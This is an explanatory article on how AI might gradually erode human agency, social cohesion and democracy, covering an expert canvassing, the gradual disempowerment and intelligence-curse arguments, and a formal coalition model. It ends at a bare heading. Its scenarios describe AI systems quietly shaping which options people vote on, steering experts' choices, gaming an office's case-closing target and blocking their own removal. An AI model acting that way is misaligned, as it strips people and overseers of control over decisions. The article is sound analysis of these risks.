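# Gradual erosion of human agency, social cohesion and democracy by AI: the case for acting early and the objections to it

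## Where the warning comes from and what it claims

Much of the argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns sudden events, such as a crippling cyberattack or a system that escapes its developers' control. Some writers and researchers think AI could do serious damage without any single disaster, by gradually weakening people's ability to decide for themselves, their ties to one another and the institutions through which they govern. They usually add that the time for effective policy is short. Critics dispute nearly every part of this, including whether AI is the cause.

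Paul Budde, who runs a telecommunications consultancy and writes a column for the news site Independent Australia, gives a compact version of the warning. In *AI is not just technology*, Budde (2026) writes that societies risk a future in which "human agency, social cohesion and democratic stability are progressively weakened" if they fail to deal with the "existential side effects" of AI. He means the unintended consequences of useful technology that end up reshaping society, whereas "existential" in writing on AI risk normally refers to extinction or something equally final. He has argued since what he calls his "1968 assessment" that people build information systems to make something more efficient and only later find out what else they have changed. For example, social media connected people but also fragmented public debate, and digital platforms raised efficiency but also concentrated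 power.

Budde thinks AI is the most powerful case so far because it is turning from a tool into infrastructure. Once banks, hospitals, employers and governments run on it, it affects which options people have as well as which one they pick. He writes that people already defer to AI outputs without questioning them, and that convenience becomes dependence. AI-generated content, he argues, erodes the shared facts that democratic politics needs, and disruption at work takes away a source of purpose and social ties as well as income. He doesn't oppose AI, and he grants that it could drive innovation and solve hard problems. He says there is only a "narrow window for action", but doesn't say how long the window is or what would close it.

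### The Elon University canvassing

Budde takes his numbers from *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, which has collected experts' forecasts about digital life for two decades. The researchers invited more than 4,000 people to take part in a survey between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The invitees included AI executives and critics, academics from many fields, officials and civil society groups. The researchers had identified about half of them in earlier studies, and any invitee could share the link. At least one question was answered by 386 people, and 251 wrote a response to an open-ended question. Of the 269 who gave a location, 62% were in North America.

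The multiple-choice questions drew about 330 to 360 answers each. Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. Asked about the period when they expected that larger role, 56% said AI would "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activity and decisions, and 45% expected most people to be only a little resilient, or not resilient at all, in adjusting to it.

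The 56% consists of 19% who said "nearly all" and 37% who said "most"; another 24% said "about half". The other answers were less gloomy. A small majority, 53%, expected people to be somewhat or very resilient, and respondents split almost evenly on whether people would be satisfied with AI's level of influence over their lives.

Budde's summary is stronger than the survey question. He writes that more than half of the experts believe AI "will guide or control most human decisions". This omits "influence", the weakest of the three verbs and so the easiest to agree with. A respondent who expected AI to influence most decisions but control very few could have ticked "most" and would be counted in Budde's majority. His sentence also comes directly after the ten-year figure, although the question referred to whatever period each respondent had already picked, and 13% had picked ten to twenty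 years. He also strengthens the claim about jobs. Anderson and Rainie write that most will change and "some will be lost", while Budde writes that "many will disappear".

The question's wording is partly to blame. *Questionnaire design* (2020), a guide hosted by Wichita State University, recommends asking about one thing at a time and avoiding "double-barreled" questions, which make people evaluate several concepts with a single answer. The Elon question has three verbs and covers both activities and decisions, so it is impossible to tell from the 56% how many respondents had control in mind. The report's executive summary also contains two errors. It puts the 13% at "20-30 years away", and it says 33% expected people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied, although the answers in the results table add up to 31%. Neither error changes the picture, but the tables are the safer source to quote.

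Anderson and Rainie openly call their survey a "non-scientific canvassing" of a nonrandom sample. Fewer than one in ten invitees responded, and people who already worried about AI may well have been more willing to write an essay about coping with it. In a 2022 canvassing on human agency, 540 people responded to more than 10,000 invitations. Pew Research Center, the Elon researchers' longtime partner, warned that those results were "not projectable" to anyone except the people who had responded. The same caution applies here, so Budde's "82 per cent of experts" should read "82% of the roughly 350 people who answered".

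The essays need similar care. Anderson and Rainie report that the "vast majority" of respondents want a coordinated "resilience infrastructure", meaning institutions and rules that help people withstand and adapt to AI, from independent safety audits to rights of appeal. None of the multiple-choice questions they published asked about this. The statement appears to rest on the essays, and the essay prompt included the question "What actions must we take right now to reinforce human and systems resilience?" Anyone who accepts the premise of that question will call for action now. A more telling result is one that surprised Rainie. As he explains in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), the researchers had been wondering about the resilience of individuals, and the respondents insisted that the response had to start with institutions. (The prompt did mention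 systems, so this wasn't wholly unprompted either.)

Random sampling would fix part of the problem. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Methodology and topline findings* (2025) describes a July 2025 poll of 1,005 US adults from a probability-based panel, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. More than half expected AI to have a significant negative effect on key human capacities over the next decade, according to the center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026). We can generalize from this poll to US adults, but not from the expert canvassing to experts. Even so, better sampling doesn't make people's beliefs about 2035 better evidence of what will happen by then.

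The canvassing offers a wide range of reasons. David Scott Krueger, an AI safety researcher, writes that reducing the risk of extinction should override everything else. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, expects AI to "profoundly benefit humanity" and thinks people learn to cope with new technology by living with it. Between these positions are dozens of proposed mechanisms, some of which can be tested. In Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Essays*, for instance, the legal scholar Fernando Barrio predicts that AI will replace judgement with defaults, so that life becomes "easier to navigate but harder to contest". Researchers could check that in a particular benefits office or bank. The canvassing can show that informed people hold such a worry and how they think the harm would come about, but not how many experts share it or whether they are right.

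### What might erode

Human agency is the ability of people to form their own judgements and act on them with effect. If a bank refuses a woman a loan because of a software score that no employee can explain, and she has nobody to appeal to, she can still judge whether the refusal was fair, but she can't do anything about it. She has lost individual agency. Collective agency is the ability of a group or a public to shape the decisions that bind it, as when residents get a say in whether their council uses such software.

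Some researchers, such as those at the Archbridge Institute, define personal agency as the belief that one can influence one's circumstances and determine one's own path. But people can keep this belief after they lose the ability. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, argues in his essay for the Elon report that someone who hands a task to an AI agent gets a "superficial sense of agency", and that someone who writes with an AI tool may feel competent while losing the skill. Surveys that ask people whether they feel in control would not detect this kind of loss.

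Social cohesion is the trust, personal ties and shared facts that let people live together and solve problems together. Center for Humane Technology's *The Issues* gives the everyday example of a friend who uses AI to draft messages, leaving the person reading them unsure who or what is on the other side. One such message does negligible harm, but the worry is what happens to friendships when everyone has reason to doubt who wrote the messages they receive.

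Democratic stability is the ability of elected government, courts, the press and civil society to keep working and to correct their own mistakes. For example, if a welfare office wrongly stops a family's payments, the family can complain to its member of parliament, a local reporter can find forty more cases, and a court can order the office to pay what it owes. The democracy would be less stable if the office couldn't reconstruct how it reached its decisions, or if the local paper had closed, even if elections still ran on schedule.

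In all three cases, erosion means a loss that happens in many small steps, none of which looks like a disaster by itself. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compares the process to the 2008 financial crisis, which no single bank caused. Companies and individuals might each adopt AI for sensible reasons, and the systems might work as designed, but together these choices could still wear down autonomy and cohesion. Janna Anderson describes the Elon respondents' central worry similarly, as "a cumulative reallocation of human agency" with no single catastrophic event.

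### How much is at stake

Claims that AI will weaken society vary widely in strength. The mildest is that AI will do damage that people can repair. Junior accountants who lean on AI might lose the ability to spot odd figures, until their firm notices and changes how it trains them. Trust in recordings might collapse after a run of fakes, then return once newsrooms and courts learn to authenticate recordings. Such damage is not a catastrophe, but it could be expensive, and the people harmed may not be the ones who benefit from the recovery.

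A stronger claim is that the damage becomes locked in, meaning very difficult or impossible to reverse. Suppose a tax office hands its assessments to an AI system. The experienced staff leave, nobody trains replacements, and the office rewrites its procedures around the software. Ten years later, going back would mean rebuilding the office, even if every official wanted to do it. Several of the Elon respondents raise similar concerns. Antoine Vergne, who organises citizen participation in government decisions, writes that once AI is embedded in infrastructure, adding democratic oversight becomes "exponentially harder". Marc Rotenberg, director of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, argues in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) for prohibiting some uses, because some harms are "irreversible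 once entrenched". Salman Khatani, a futurist in Karachi, estimates that the policy window, the period in which a measure can still change the outcome with acceptable expense and disruption, is five to ten years. These are informed guesses, and nobody in the canvassing measured how quickly reversal becomes harder.

The strongest claim, known as the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, is that people permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (2025) presents this as a "different pathway to existential catastrophe" that needs no abrupt event. "Existential" has its graver sense here, but it doesn't necessarily mean extinction. Humanity might survive, perhaps in comfort, but never again be able to change its course.

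Budde doesn't go that far. "Progressively weakened" is compatible with the mildest claim, but his narrow window fits better with lock-in. If societies could repair the damage at any time, they would have much less reason to hurry, although prevention might still be easier than repair. Each claim also needs different evidence. Experiments can show whether people lose a skill and whether they get it back. Evidence for lock-in has to come more from the history of institutions and regulation, and the case for permanent loss has to rest largely on argument, since no such loss has happened yet.

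By late 2026, AI chatbots are ordinary consumer products. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. In January 2025, 53% of Americans in households earning less than $50,000 said they used such tools.

People who argue about where this leads take four main positions. Some think the danger is serious because small losses add up and may worsen one another. Some think action must come early, before dependence sets in. Others, including Thierer, think the danger is overstated and that people will adapt as they have before. And some say the erosion was underway well before chatbots, so AI at most speeds it up. These positions overlap. Budde, for example, thinks the danger is serious and the time to act is short, but he also says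 that AI is speeding up trends that social media had already made visible.

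## The case that gradual erosion is a serious danger

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for the gradual disempowerment hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that it could come true even if AI improves only step by step and no AI system ever tries to seize power. David Krueger, one of the six authors, put extinction above every other concern in his essay for the Elon report. A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and by October 2026 CBS News had brought the idea to general audiences in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

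AI researchers normally use "alignment" for the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users want. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word to whole institutions, so an economy or a state is aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They think today's institutions do this fairly well, partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That need protects people, though most of us have never noticed it, and it goes away if AI takes over those roles.

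### A state that stops needing its people

One imaginary country can illustrate all six of the paper's core claims. Its government collects 100 billion a year. About 80 billion comes from taxes on what people earn and buy, 12 billion from taxes on company profits, and the rest from fees and other sources. It runs decent schools and clinics, holds fair elections and mostly leaves its critics alone.

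Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that institutions like these broadly satisfy people's preferences, but that nothing guarantees they will. Governments have seized property, revoked rights and driven their citizens to commit genocide, and a country can change this drastically within a few years.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people keep institutions serving their interests in two ways. They influence institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and without trying, because institutions can't run without human work and thought. If a finance minister lets the schools decay, voters may throw the government out. But even a minister with no fear of elections would have a reason to keep the schools going, since badly educated workers earn less and pay less tax. Similarly, an army needs soldiers who will obey, and a broadcaster needs viewers. Kulveit and colleagues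 think we underrate the influence that comes from being needed, because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

Now suppose AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most work, and over twenty years the country's companies replace most of their staff. Revenue from taxes on wages and spending falls from 80 billion to 20 billion, while revenue from taxes on profits, mostly from AI, rises from 12 billion to 90 billion. The government is richer than before, but an extra year of schooling now adds almost no revenue, and a general strike would stop very little. The third claim is that as institutions rely less on people, people lose some of their power to steer them. The paper argues that a state funded by AI profits would have "little incentive to ensure citizens' representation".

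The argument is most open to challenge here, because citizens would still have the vote. Retired people do little paid work, but elected governments tend to look after them because they vote. Perhaps a whole country could live as its pensioners do, on a share of the AI profits. To rule this out, Kulveit and colleagues must show that the vote would lose force once the state no longer needed its citizens. On their reading of history, even the worst regimes have relied on people, which left those people some influence and meant that regimes that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. A government that ignores an election today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and police officers who refuse orders. Once machines do the work, generate the tax revenue and patrol the streets, it would risk much less. How far the power of the vote in a settled democracy depends on these threats is an open question,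 and a large part of the case depends on the answer.

The government could try to keep people in their jobs, but it would run into competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, at every level, those who resist the pressure to replace people will lose out to those who don't. A company that keeps its human accountants has higher costs than a rival that replaces them with AI. If parliament bans such replacements, companies can move to the country next door and take most of the 90 billion with them. So every company and every government might prefer that everyone held back, yet each might still replace people or allow it.

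The fourth claim is that some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI could be more effective at earning those rewards. Suppose the budget of the country's benefits office depends on how quickly it closes cases. Human caseworkers exploit this a little by rejecting incomplete forms. An AI system trained on the same target could learn which request for further documents makes a claimant give up. Every letter would comply with the rules, and the office's figures would improve.

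Institutions can also fail people without AI replacing anyone. *Sociopolitical Risks of AI* gives the example of a public agency that receives a million coherent submissions, all within its rules, and can't process them. Each might come from a citizen whose AI assistant was helpful and did nothing wrong, but the public can no longer make itself heard through consultation. This adds to the case for worry because it could happen with existing AI and without mass unemployment.

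The fifth claim is that the institutions depend on one another, so problems in one make problems in the others worse. This could make it harder to use one institution to repair another. In the imaginary country, parliament might propose to tax AI profits heavily and pay everyone an income, but AI companies spend part of those profits on lobbying against the tax and persuading the public that it would ruin the economy. If they succeed, they have more to spend next time. Meanwhile, AI systems write much of the news and keep many people company, which gives whoever directs those systems, including the state, new influence over what citizens think. That makes it harder for citizens to organise against their loss of pay and political power.

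The last claim is that if the economy, culture and the state all drift away from what people want, people would become disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". At first the citizens of the imaginary country might live well on state payments, but if a later government cut the payments, they would have no way to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is plausible too, because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. The land and electricity that keep people alive would have other uses, and people would have little money to bid for them.

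No step in this story requires an AI system to malfunction. The benefits system in the example does exactly what the office asked for. The paper therefore argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough. It also says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

But this account depends on AI becoming a better alternative to people in almost every role, including companionship and government. Jedlička, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The six claims also vary in how well they are supported. Institutions have turned on people before, and money buys influence in everyday politics, so there is evidence for those two claims. But no society has yet stopped needing its people, so any claim about what would happen then is an inference.

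*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) calls disempowerment permanent only once people have no realistic way to get their influence back. Handing decisions to AI isn't permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to take them back and have something to replace the AI with. The paper also argues that each step towards a permanent loss needs its own argument. For the imaginary country, one would therefore have to show that parliament in year twenty could no longer raise the tax, restaff the benefits office or get its orders carried out, not just that revenue had shifted.

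### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) use these governments to predict how rulers would behave once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people do, supplied the income.

In their account, large organizations such as states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect whether those in charge stay in power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A state that taxes its citizens gains when they become more productive, so it builds schools, roads and reliable courts. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms have offered free meals and laundry because they had to compete for programmers.

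A rentier state, by contrast, lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers need to invest only enough to extract and ship the oil, and they gain little from educating people outside the industry. Countries rich in natural resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine point to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where almost three quarters of the people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite an estimated $24 trillion in untapped minerals. They expect AI to cause a similar "intelligence curse," in which powerful organizations lose their reason to invest in people once AI brings in the money.

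Oil money doesn't always have this effect. The essays cite a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were poor autocracies that came to earn similar sums from natural resources, slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality only fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by arguing that rulers who face a credible threat of revolt share the wealth in order to survive.

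This supports the theory in one way, since it suggests that the Omani government spent money on its people because it had reason to fear them. It also makes the prediction for AI more pessimistic, because Drago and Laine expect AI to help states spot nearly every threat early and cheap autonomous drones to make uprisings hopeless. An autocrat with such tools could behave like Equatorial Guinea's ruler with little risk.

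They give other reasons why AI could be worse than oil. Oil runs out, so oil states have a long-term reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and AI and robots might do all three. A preference for human teachers wouldn't help much if parents had no money to pay them and the state had no financial reason to do so. Companies wouldn't need ordinary customers either, since the owners of land, energy, data centres and robots could trade with one another and use what they produced for their own goals, such as gaining territory or building a colony on Mars.

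Norway is the obvious exception. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people are among the best off in the world. Drago and Laine credit this to excellent government, and note that Norway had been a stable democracy with little corruption for decades before it found oil. They doubt that many countries could copy Norway.

Norway is also a problem for their proposed warning sign. They write that we'll know the curse is taking hold when the sources of state revenue look more like those of resource states than like the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022. Their list of resource states includes Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which gets about a third from mining. These shares are nearly the same, but the citizens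 of the two countries live very differently. A rising share of revenue from AI would show that a government needs its people less financially, but to tell whether it had begun to neglect them, we would have to look at what it spends and on whom.

If the comparison holds, the danger is somewhat narrower, because countries that enter the AI transition with honest officials and working elections have a fair chance of sharing the proceeds. Other countries have a poor chance. Drago and Laine more or less accept this, calling democracy a likely precondition for escaping the curse. But they worry that few countries have institutions like Norway's and that freedom has been declining worldwide for 19 years.

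The intelligence curse also ends somewhat differently from gradual disempowerment. Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge of the powerful organizations, "at least for a while". Most of humanity loses out to a few owners and officials, an outcome called power concentration. Another chapter of *The Intelligence Curse* warns that this hierarchy could become permanent, with no way left to rise. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the owners and officials would eventually lose control too, because a chief executive who overrules the company's AI too often loses to a competitor who doesn't.

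### Harms that pile up

In both of these arguments, the economy can flourish while people lose influence over it. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different danger, which she calls "accumulative" risk. Abrupt disasters, which she calls "decisive" risks, dominate writing on AI catastrophe. In an accumulative catastrophe, AI causes a series of smaller, connected disruptions that each wear away some of society's resilience. Eventually the damage crosses a critical threshold, and an event that society could once have absorbed sets off a collapse from which it can't recover.

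Suppose that over a decade a country suffers a wave of convincing fake videos, a series of AI-assisted attacks on its hospitals and a sudden loss of office jobs. It survives all of them, but people stop believing official announcements, the hospitals use up their reserves, and the government borrows heavily to support the unemployed. Then the electricity grid fails for two weeks. Ten years earlier, people would have followed emergency instructions and the hospitals would have coped. Now people act on rumours and empty the shops, and there is no money for repairs. An inquiry might blame the grid failure, but the main cause would be the trust, reserves and money the country had already lost.

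Thresholds like this are hard to locate, but MIT describes a formal model that shows how one could arise. When AI agents give people accurate answers, people put less effort into learning for themselves. That learning also maintains the general knowledge that everyone shares, so this shared knowledge shrinks. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off, so harm can accumulate because the technology works well. Much depends on whether shared knowledge stays above a critical level. The model gives a reason to expect a tipping point, but it doesn't show that any real community is near one.

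People who compare scenarios of AI catastrophe often overlook processes like these. Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* criticises a philosophical model of how humanity might survive AI for omitting accumulative risks. She suspects the omission reflects how many people in AI safety picture the causes of a catastrophe. If you imagine one system that either does or doesn't destroy humanity, you will look for a single thing that stops it.

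Others merge Kasirzadeh's account with gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, defines its category of "gradual or accumulative loss of control" in Kasirzadeh's way, as weakening resilience followed by a critical event. But it illustrates the category with a scenario of gradual disempowerment that requires no critical event, in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford what they need to survive.

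The two dangers call for different remedies. Better hospital security and a larger emergency reserve would make the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes less likely, but they would do little about the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because even a perfectly secure hospital doesn't need nurses if AI runs it. The warning signs also differ. In an accumulative catastrophe, things visibly go wrong one after another, though people may not connect them, whereas gradual disempowerment could look like success for decades, with rising profits and fewer mistakes. Both could happen in the same country, and a population that had lost its economic weight would find it hard to demand repairs.

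### Counting who can still decide

If the danger lies in crossing a threshold, it would help to know how far away it is. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to track the loss of human agency. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, a US research organization. They focus on collective agency and build on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions.

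The central idea is the decisive coalition, a group whose members, when they agree on a choice, get their way however everyone else votes. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. Four members can also force a decision, but one of them is not needed. There are 5! / (3! × 2!) = 10 ways to choose three members out of five, so the committee has ten minimal decisive coalitions.

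Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and who belongs to them. To see what these can detect, suppose a town has a committee of five residents who decide welfare policy, and replaces them one by one with AI systems that have full voting rights.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
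| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row has ten minimal coalitions of three members. Only their composition changes, so anyone who tracked just their number and size would notice no difference. With two AI members, only one of the ten is all human. The three remaining people can still carry any decision, but only if they all agree. Otherwise the winning side needs an AI system's vote.

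The number of all-human coalitions does not fall in proportion to people's control, though. It falls most at the first replacement, from ten to four, a drop of 60%, when the four remaining people can still easily outvote the single AI system. The third replacement lowers it only from one to zero, but that is when control changes hands, because the AI members can then decide everything by themselves if they agree.

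The count also leaves out how the members are likely to vote. Suppose that both AI members run on the same model and always agree, and that each of the three people is equally likely to vote either way. The AI pair loses only if all three people oppose it, so it wins 7 times out of 8. Each person is on the winning side 62.5% of the time, compared with about 69% in a committee of five independent people. If the two AI systems voted independently, no member would have an advantage. The coalitions are the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal when a handful of companies supply most of the models.

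Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose agency. The replacements in the table combine two of them: human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part in decisions, and AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. Disenfranchisement can also happen alone. If the town removes two residents from the committee because software now prepares most of the cases, the other three decide by majority among themselves. Each of the three minimal coalitions then consists of two humans, so the composition looks perfect even though two residents have lost their say.

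The remaining pathway, AI agenda control, is harder to see because the AI has no vote but shapes which options people vote on. Suppose the committee has its original five human members and needs to clear a backlog of benefit claims. The town could hire caseworkers, buy an automated system or pay a contractor. All five members would like hiring best. Of the other two options, three members prefer the automated system and two prefer the contractor. An AI assistant draws up the shortlist and drops hiring because it rates the cost too high. The committee then votes three to two for the automated system. Nobody has broken a rule and all ten minimal coalitions are human, but the town gets a system that every member likes less than hiring, which they never saw as an option.

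This shows up in the model if one counts decisions over all possible options. No group of residents, not even all five, could choose hiring over automation, so no human coalition was decisive for that choice. But someone would have to know that hiring had been possible. For this reason, Boudreaux calls agenda control "practically invisible" in a RAND interview, *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). As a precaution, he writes down his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything.

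An AI can steer people even when they know the alternatives. In a randomised trial reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin), 50 data analysis experts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Is a single coalition always a loss?

Moon and Boudreaux formally define the model's end state, in which agency has eroded as far as it can, as "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". The town reaches this state if it lets one AI system settle every question, because that system is then the only minimal coalition.

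However, the definition also fits a committee of five residents who decide everything unanimously. No four of them can decide without the fifth, so the only minimal coalition is the whole committee. Few people would say these residents have lost their agency, since none of them can be overruled. The definition also fits a committee whose human chair decides everything, but in that case the other four members have clearly lost theirs.

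When there is only one minimal coalition, as in each of these cases, it follows from the definition that every group able to force a decision must include everyone in that coalition. Each member of the coalition therefore has a veto, and the votes of people outside it never make a difference. Whether this is a loss of human agency depends on who is outside. Nobody is outside under unanimity, four residents are when the chair decides, and all five are when the AI system decides.

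So the number of minimal coalitions can't identify the end state without the model's other metrics. Coalition size distinguishes unanimity, where all five members must agree, from rule by one, and composition distinguishes the human chair from the AI system. Boudreaux supplies the missing condition in the RAND interview, where he says that in the end state "the AIs are in control". With that condition, the test gives the right answer in all three cases. An auditor who looked only for a single minimal coalition would flag a jury that has to be unanimous.

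Unanimity has its own problem, which the coalition count does capture. When everyone has a veto, the group may be unable to act, or to change the rule that paralyses it. This happened in Poland's parliament in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when a single deputy could block legislation. If a town required its three residents and two AI systems to agree on everything, no one could overrule the residents, but either system could block any decision, including its own removal.

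Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to leave the end state. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing systems from so many decisions would be slow and expensive. Only the first reason follows from the structure of the coalitions. The other two depend on staff, training and budgets, which a count of votes doesn't include. A town could keep five residents on its committee, with all ten coalitions human, and still be unable to turn the software off because nobody there knows how to process a claim without it.

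## The case for acting early and the case for waiting

A town where nobody remembers how to process a claim could have avoided the problem cheaply a few years earlier, by keeping some caseworkers in practice. People who warn of a narrow window think society at large is in a similar position now. Budde asserts that the window exists without arguing for it, but other writers supply the pieces of an argument, which goes roughly like this:

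1. Gradual erosion is hard to see in its early stages.
2. The longer it continues, the more it costs to reverse.
3. It weakens the institutions that would have to reverse it.
4. So early action is worth more than it costs.

A benefits office that closes cases faster every year looks healthy, even while its staff lose the ability to check the software's answers. In the press release for Anderson and Rainie's report, Anderson says people may find it harder to "question, contest or even notice what has changed", partly because the drift can look like progress. The tax office that lost its experienced staff illustrates the second premise. The third draws on Kulveit and colleagues' argument that problems in one institution worsen problems in the others.

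Even if all of this is true, the drawbacks of acting early might outweigh the benefits. Society would give up some of the benefits of AI, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that drastic intervention has dangers of its own. Early action also needs institutions that can act now. Rainie told Elon News Network, a student newsroom, that trust in government, public education and religious organisations has fallen over recent generations, and that "we're going to have to rebuild the institutions that we've lost trust in" (*Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact*, 2026). If these institutions are already too weak to respond, acting early could fail for the same reason as acting late.

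If erosion is hard to see early, that also weakens the case for acting early, because officials will have little evidence about what to prevent. They might protect a skill that nobody will miss instead of one that everybody needs.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the value of waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know which changes it will need. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A council that has used benefits software for a month can cancel the contract, but it has no record of wrongful refusals to justify cancelling. After ten years it has that record, but it no longer employs the caseworkers who could do the work without the software.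 Petrol cars are a familiar example. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) points out that people knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones before drivers began to switch in significant numbers.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose faults they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than rely on better prediction. The council might therefore sign a contract it can end at short notice and have caseworkers keep processing a few claims a week by hand. It can do both without knowing what will go wrong. So his dilemma supports early action that keeps later choices open much better than it supports early bans.

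Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value." In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A developer can put off building until next year but can't restore the wilderness after building. If people might learn more about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has option value, which an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year. Option value doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, but it arises only when one of the choices is hard to undo and useful information will arrive in the meantime.

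### A two-period example

Suppose a government can adopt AI throughout its public services or only in a limited set of offices. Full adoption yields 10 billion in each of two periods, and limited adoption yields 6 billion. Full adoption has a 15% chance of proving harmful, which would cost 40 billion in the second period. Limited adoption does no harm, and the government values both periods equally.

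| Choice in period one | Assumption | Expected total (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Full adoption | The government can't reverse it | 14.0 |
| Limited adoption | It reveals whether full adoption is harmful | 15.4 |
| Limited adoption | It reveals nothing | 12.0 |
| Full adoption | The government can reverse it before the harm occurs | 19.4 |

Irreversible full adoption yields 10 twice, minus an expected loss of 0.15 × 40 = 6, for a total of 14.0. The total is lower because the government cannot undo the harm if it occurs.

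Suppose limited adoption yields 6 billion in the first period and reveals whether full adoption is safe. In the second period, the government expands to full adoption if it is safe (0.85 × 10 = 8.5) and keeps adoption limited if it isn't (0.15 × 6 = 0.9), for an expected total of 15.4 billion over both periods. Without learning, the government's best choice is limited adoption in both periods, which yields 12.0 billion, so the information is worth 3.4 billion.

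If the government can reverse full adoption in time, it gets 10 immediately, then 8.5 + 0.9 as before, for a total of 19.4. Restraint has no advantage in this case, because the government can change course later either way. The result assumes that full adoption reveals the harm before the damage is done and that reversing it causes no loss.

The choice also depends on the probability of harm, p. Irreversible full adoption is worth 20 − 40p, and limited adoption with learning is worth 16 − 4p, so limited adoption is better once p exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If the government learns nothing from limited adoption, p has to exceed 20%, so at 15% the case for restraint depends entirely on what the government learns from it.

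In practice, it is uncertain whether limited adoption would expose the harm and whether full adoption could be reversed. If full adoption is irreversible, limited adoption is the better choice only if it has at least about a 74% chance of exposing the harm. If limited adoption is certain to expose the harm, full adoption is still better when the government has more than about a 26% chance of being able to reverse that adoption. On these numbers, someone who favours restraint has to be fairly confident both that limited adoption would expose the harm and that full adoption would be hard to reverse.

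This makes the tension in the argument for a narrow window more precise. High costs of reversal favour restraint. But if erosion is hard to see, the example moves towards the row with 12.0, where restraint loses. An advocate of early action can reply that erosion is hard to see only when nobody looks for it, and that limited adoption gives people a chance to look.

Another reply is that 40 billion is far too low. If the cost were 4,000 billion, limited adoption would be better than irreversible full adoption whenever the probability of the worst outcome was above 0.2%, even if limited adoption revealed nothing. People who take permanent disempowerment seriously often reason this way. The conclusion then depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be and whether its probability is one in a hundred or one in a million, and no experiment can settle either question.

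### Why an economy might adopt AI slowly

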